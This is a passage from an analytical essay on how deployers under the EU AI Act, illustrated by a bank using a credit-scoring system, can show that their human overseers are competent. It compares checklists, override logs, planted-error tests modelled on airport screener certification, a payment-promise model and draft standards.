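Even then the plea would probably fail, because the Act doesn't oblige a bank to use a high-risk system. The bank can comply by assessing loans as it did before. If the four premises are true, no deployer may lawfully use such a system, but a deployer can always obey that prohibition. A deployer required by national law to use the system would have a better case, but EU law takes precedence when the two conflict.

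The principle of proportionality would help a deployer more. EU judges interpret a law in light of its purpose, and oversight exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could argue that the strict reading defeats that purpose if following it sends applicants back to officers who wrongly refuse more of them than the system does. This argument supports the record-based reading, but deployers would still have to supply a competent overseer.

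Article 26(5) supports the view that, under the Act, deployers should stop using an unmanageable system. It requires them to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk in the sense of Article 79. Article 79 takes its definition of risk from product safety law, under which a product presents a risk if the possible harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose.

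The duty to suspend arises from signs of unacceptable harm, not just from the bank's overseer being less accurate than the system. A bank that can't see its system's faults won't see those signs. Article 26(5) therefore depends on someone watching the figures, and it would rarely lead a bank that had adopted the formal reading to suspend its system.

Suspending a system can also harm the people the suspension is meant to protect, which the article doesn't mention. Suppose the bank finds that its system wrongly refuses 40 in 1,000 self-employed applicants. The instructions led it to expect 20, but its own officers would wrongly refuse 60. The bank could argue that the system's harm is still reasonable and acceptable compared with the alternative. That argument would be weaker if the 40 were mostly women, since a lower total doesn't excuse discrimination.

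If the harm goes beyond what is acceptable, the bank has to suspend the system, and somebody has to assess the applications that arrive the next morning. A bank whose officers still practise without the score can manage that, but a bank that has let those officers go would find the duty very hard to meet because it lacks the staff, regardless of how good the system was.

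## How a deployer can show that its overseers are competent

Suppose that in early 2028 the market surveillance authority asks the bank to show that its loan officer is competent to oversee the scoring system. The bank can't use her accuracy as evidence, because the system predicts default better than she does. If the record-based reading of the duty is right, the bank has to show that she knows where the system fails and acts on that knowledge. The Act doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

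### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of testing. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the officer has been trained on the system's limits and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick, and auditors already work this way with other products. But an officer could satisfy every item and still approve every score. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, because an auditor could always add another skill or a maximum shift length.

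The other way is to run an experiment. The bank would watch its officers work with the system for a set period and measure whether they notice bad outputs and override the ones they should. It could also compare two arrangements, such as a screen with an explanation panel and one without. This measures what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but it requires people who can design and analyse such studies, and the results may not hold at another bank. It is also unclear whether the bank should repeat the experiment after every software update or new hire.

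Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and running an experiment only where the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A bank that ticked every box would never run the experiment, although its officers might be the ones who most need testing. Running a small experiment in every case would be safer than running a thorough one only in doubtful cases.

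Langer and colleagues also warn that almost any arrangement could count as compliant without concrete standards, and that in hindsight a company can defend whatever it did as the best possible option. A bank can guard against this by writing down the result it will accept before it tests its overseers.

### Training records and tests of knowledge

Training records are the easiest evidence to collect, and Article 26(2) requires training. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that training include real cases in which the system was wrong, because research has found that seeing failures during training can reduce automation bias. A record of the failures an officer has practised on is therefore better evidence than a certificate of attendance.

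Even a good training record shows only what the bank taught. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training and still followed planted errors. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) calls procedural evidence of this kind a poor proxy for the ability to oversee. He cites a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

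Training records also don't cover working conditions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data with welfare claims to identify supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. The bank's evidence should therefore include how many files each officer handles in a day.

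The bank could also test the officer on the system's stated limits by giving her 12 applications, six of them from groups for which the instructions for use describe the system as unreliable. She would have to pick those out and say what she would do about each. Someone who guessed on every file would get ten or more right only about one time in 50. The test takes an hour, and the bank can repeat it whenever the provider updates the system.

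This is direct evidence of the understanding that point (a) of Article 14(4) describes. However, the officer knows during the test that something is wrong with six of the files. She gets no such warning in her ordinary work, and Walter's experiment with a biased algorithm suggests that people who recognise bad advice don't necessarily correct it.

### Overrides and what became of them

The system's logs record what the officer did, but the override rate, which managers usually look at, is hard to interpret. According to the EDPS, an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could mean that the officers never think for themselves, or that the system is usually right.

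Suppose the bank's system is right 95% of the time. An officer who corrected every error and changed nothing else would override 5% of its scores and raise accuracy to 100%. An officer who overrode a random 5% would lower it to about 90.5%. An authority that saw only the override rate couldn't tell the two officers apart.

The logs become more useful if the officer records her own view before the score appears, which the EDPS suggests for decisions that aren't urgent. The bank then has her first opinion, the score and the final decision. If she follows the score nearly every time it differs from her opinion, even when she has seen a document the system hasn't, she isn't using what she knows. The bank can also see from the logs that she spends eight seconds on each refusal, or that most of her overrides favour applicants of her own nationality.

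Someone has to read a sample of these logs. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate and recommends including both positive and negative outcomes. A flat rate will include few decisions about small groups. If 2% of the bank's 2,000 decisions in a month concern people who have recently moved to the country, a 10% sample contains about four of them. The bank should sample more heavily where the instructions for use list weaknesses in the system.

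Later outcomes can show whether the overrides were good. Suppose the officer approves 60 applicants whom the system would have refused, with an average score of 0.15. If the scores were right, about nine would default, and there would be only about a 4% chance of four or fewer defaults. So if only four default, she probably knew something that the scores didn't reflect. This is the best evidence the bank can get of her judgement in real cases, but it takes a year or more to arrive and covers only the applicants she approved against the score. It isn't available for asylum decisions or essay marks.

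The checklist also recommends testing operators periodically without the system. Practice sessions on old loans can double as these tests. If an operator's unaided accuracy fell from one year to the next, that would be an early sign that she is losing the skill she needs to override the system well.

### A test with planted errors

A bank can also plant errors. A tester changes something in an application and sees whether the officer notices. The tester doesn't need to be better than the system at predicting default, because she knows what is wrong with the file. This also works when nobody ever learns the outcome. An immigration office could plant a false date in a system's summary of an asylum claim without knowing whether the claimant is in danger.

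Suppose the officer reviews 1,000 files over five weeks, and 50 of them contain a planted fault.

| Files | Number | Flagged by the officer |
|---|---|---|
| One of two incomes is missing | 20 | 19 |
| The applicant is outside the system's scope | 15 | 14 |
| The score belongs to another applicant | 15 | 7 |
| Nothing changed | 950 | 38 |

She catches 40 of the 50 planted errors, or 80%. With so few trials, her true rate is probably between about 67% and 89% (the 95% interval). If the bank's pass mark is 75%, she hasn't yet shown that she meets it. She would need to catch 44 for the lower end of the interval to exceed 75%. If she scored 80% on 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%.

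Waiting for natural errors would take far longer. If the system is wrong 0.5% of the time, 50 errors would turn up in about 10,000 decisions. At 40 files a day, that is 250 working days, more than a year for most employees, and even then nobody would know which 50 decisions were wrong.

The bank can use the unchanged files to measure her false alarm rate. She flagged 38 of the 950, or 4%. Around five of the 950 probably contain a natural error, so a colleague has to check the 38 flagged files before the bank counts them as false alarms.

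The 80% depends heavily on which errors the tester planted, so it doesn't mean that she catches 80% of the system's real errors. She did well on missing incomes and out-of-scope applicants, which any careful person can spot, and badly on swapped scores. The tester planted no subtle errors, such as a score of 0.08 for an applicant whose real risk is 15%, because nobody knows an individual applicant's real risk. A bank that wanted a flattering result could plant 50 missing incomes, so an authority should ask to see the planted files as well as the percentage.

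The test may also overstate her ability because faults are about ten times more common in it than in her normal work, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. One remedy is to plant faults in her work permanently. Since she can't tell which faults are planted, the higher rate becomes her normal rate, and she has a reason to keep looking.

Planting errors in live work can harm applicants. If the officer approves a planted file, the bank must not release any money, and if she refuses one, it must not send a letter to a real person. The EDPS checklist recommends injecting anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, but only where the exercise doesn't affect individuals or worsen the operators' performance. The bank could do this by copying closed applications, changing the names and mixing the copies into the queue.

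### How airports test their screeners

EU law already requires tests like this at airports. Security staff who check X-ray images of bags have a task much like the officer's, since almost every bag is harmless and a missed weapon could be disastrous. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets the rules for threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, or shows an image of a whole bag that contains one.

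Under the January 2020 wording, the equipment must give the screener no sign that a fictional threat is coming. After she responds or fails to respond, it displays a message that the threat was fictional and shows her the image again. Each screener logs in under her own identifier, and the system must be able to store her results for at least 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the projected threats are realistic and relevant.

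The screener learns from the message within seconds that the threat was a test, so she has no reason to blame the machine. This partly addresses Bainbridge's worry that artificial failures make operators distrust a system.

The original regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, also allows software to clear simple X-ray images by itself and pass the rest to a person, much as a bank might accept confident scores without review. The software must not clear an image that contains a projected threat, because the screeners would then miss the tests meant for them. A bank that plants errors to test its overseers would need the same rule.

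*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* tightened the rules on certifying screeners from 1 January 2026. The AI Act has hardly any equivalent rules for human overseers.

| | Airport X-ray screener | Overseer of a high-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| To start work | Passes a theory test or interview, a practical test and a standard image test | Has "the necessary competence, training and authority" |
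| Who decides | The national authority, or a body independent of employers and trainers, though an approved instructor may run the practical test | The deployer |
| Continuing practice | Six hours of image training and testing every six months, or projected threats on the job | No set amount |
| Renewal | At least every three years | No rule |
| After failing renewal | Loses the right to do the work, normally within three months | No rule, but the deployer still needs a competent overseer |

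Airports show that an employer can measure how well each person detects rare errors during normal work, and can do so for years. Errors are harder to define in lending, because lenders can disagree about whether a score is unfair, while everyone agrees that a gun in a bag is a threat. As Langer and colleagues point out, fairness has several definitions that can't all hold at once. A bank that wants to plant unfair scores therefore has to choose a definition first, for example that two applicants who differ only in nationality should get the same score.

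Building a library of errors is also expensive for a single bank. For on-the-job training, airports need a library of at least 6,000 images showing at least 1,500 different threat articles. The scoring company sees failures at all its customers, so it could build one library for all of them, much as it already has to describe the system's known limits.

### What to do with a poor result

The officer caught only 7 of the 15 swapped scores. With a sample that small, her true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%, so the bank should first plant more swapped scores. If the result holds, the right response depends on what she missed.

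The deployer can narrow the use of the system. If an officer kept missing applicants outside the system's scope, such as sole traders, the bank could have the software exclude them from scoring automatically and have officers assess them by hand. Officers alone would then decide those applications, which is acceptable if the system was never meant for such applicants.

The deployer can have a second person check some files. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which one person reviews the other's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows what the other decided. A parallel check is better here because a colleague who sees the first verdict tends to agree with it. If two officers each catch 80% of planted errors independently and a flag from either is enough, together they catch 96%. They also flag nearly twice as many correct files, about 8% instead of 4%. The real gain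 will be smaller because people tend to miss the same hard cases.

The bank can change the officer's task. People are bad at comparing similar applicants, so software can do that and flag pairs with very different scores. The officer can then spend her time on payslips and contracts, where she did well. But the bank can't drop a check that the provider's instructions assign to a person, so it may have to ask the provider to change the measure.

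The deployer can also stop using the system, at least for some decisions. This is the right response when overseers miss serious errors that nobody can undo, as with software that expels students during an exam.

A very good result can also show that the system needs too much correcting, if the officer keeps finding natural errors. The EDPS checklist advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent intervention to work properly.

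A bank that tests its overseers can create evidence against itself. If it records a 47% catch rate and does nothing, authorities could treat that as negligence, which they weigh when they set a fine. A bank that never tests has no such record. Authorities could remove this incentive not to test by treating a missing test as worse than a poor result followed by a change. Nothing in the Act requires them to, although Article 99 lets them give credit for the measures a firm has taken.

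### A promise to pay instead of a test

In a model published in September 2026, Bauer assumes that none of this testing can settle the matter. He argues that nobody can tell from a system's output whether the human overseeing it could have stepped in, and that this ability decays when the system is good. A firm can therefore prove it only by promising to pay if things go wrong. A firm whose experts have lost their skills would find such a promise too expensive to make, so making it is evidence that a firm's experts have kept theirs.

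The promised payment has to exceed the client's loss, because she collects only when she can prove the failure. If the loss is €10,000 and she can prove the failure 40% of the time, the firm must promise €25,000 for her to break even on average. In general, the payment must be at least the loss divided by the probability of proof. It must also be small enough that the firm can pay it and a court will enforce it.

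The last condition produces the model's main result. English courts will enforce a payment larger than the loss if it is proportionate to a legitimate interest, and Bauer supposes that preserving human skills could be one. But that interest exists only if clients can buy proven skill, which requires courts to be enforcing such payments already. In one stable outcome, courts allow only compensation and nobody can prove their skill. If the legal conditions are generous enough, there is also a second, in which courts allow larger payments and the promises work as proof of skill. A shock, such as insurers withdrawing cover for AI, can push a market from the second outcome into the first, and restoring the cover doesn't reverse the change.

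A computer has checked the core of the proof, so the doubts are about its assumptions. Bauer calibrated the model from legal sources rather than estimating it from data, and he knows of no court that has recognised the interest he describes. He also discloses that he runs a compliance firm.

Planting errors for overseers to find can show part of their ability, though not how well they catch subtle errors. Bauer writes that a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can, but airport authorities verify a very similar one every day. The claim that only a promise to pay can certify oversight is therefore too strong.

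A promise to pay for missed errors works badly in lending, because a refused applicant can almost never prove that she would have repaid. If she could prove it one time in 100, the bank would have to promise 100 times her loss for the expected payment to equal that loss. The promise also would not fulfil Article 26(2), which requires a competent overseer whether or not the bank pays compensation. It is mainly useful as an incentive, because a bank that has to pay has a reason to keep its officers in practice and to run the tests honestly.

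### Official guidance so far

The European standards bodies have drafted a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Another part of the series, prEN 18229-1, deals only with logging (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

The table of contents on DIN's website includes a clause on testing for automation bias and another on training material. The only competence requirements it lists are for people who review remote biometric identification, so there are probably none for the bank's loan officer. It also lists retrospective review as a category of oversight measure, along with alerts and continuous monitoring, which gives some support to the view that checking a system's record can count as oversight.

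The standard could be final fairly soon. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the bodies may skip the formal vote on an AI standard if the comment round goes well, and leave the comments for the next version. But Article 14 binds the provider, so a standard built on it will help the scoring company prove that people can oversee its system, but won't prove that the bank chose the right person. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a published European standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but none on the competence of overseers.

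An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also in preparation. It became a public draft in November 2025, and the German comment period ended in February 2026. According to its scope statement, it is for organisations of every type, so a bank could use it. But it offers guidance, and following it would not create a presumption that the bank complies with the AI Act.

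The Commission has not yet published its guidelines on the high-risk duties. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the May 2026 draft guidelines on classification appeared more than three months after the Commission's deadline. If the guidelines on the duties are similarly late, deployers will have little time to use them before December 2027.

The draft template in the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* is the closest thing to a form for this evidence. Banks that score consumers' credit are among the deployers who must complete the assessment, notify the authority of the results and update the assessment when something changes. The AI Office, the Commission's AI department, invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, with applications due by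 4 December 2026. Article 27 requires deployers to describe their oversight measures but not to prove that they work. A bank that has tested its officers could still include the results and the pass mark it set beforehand.
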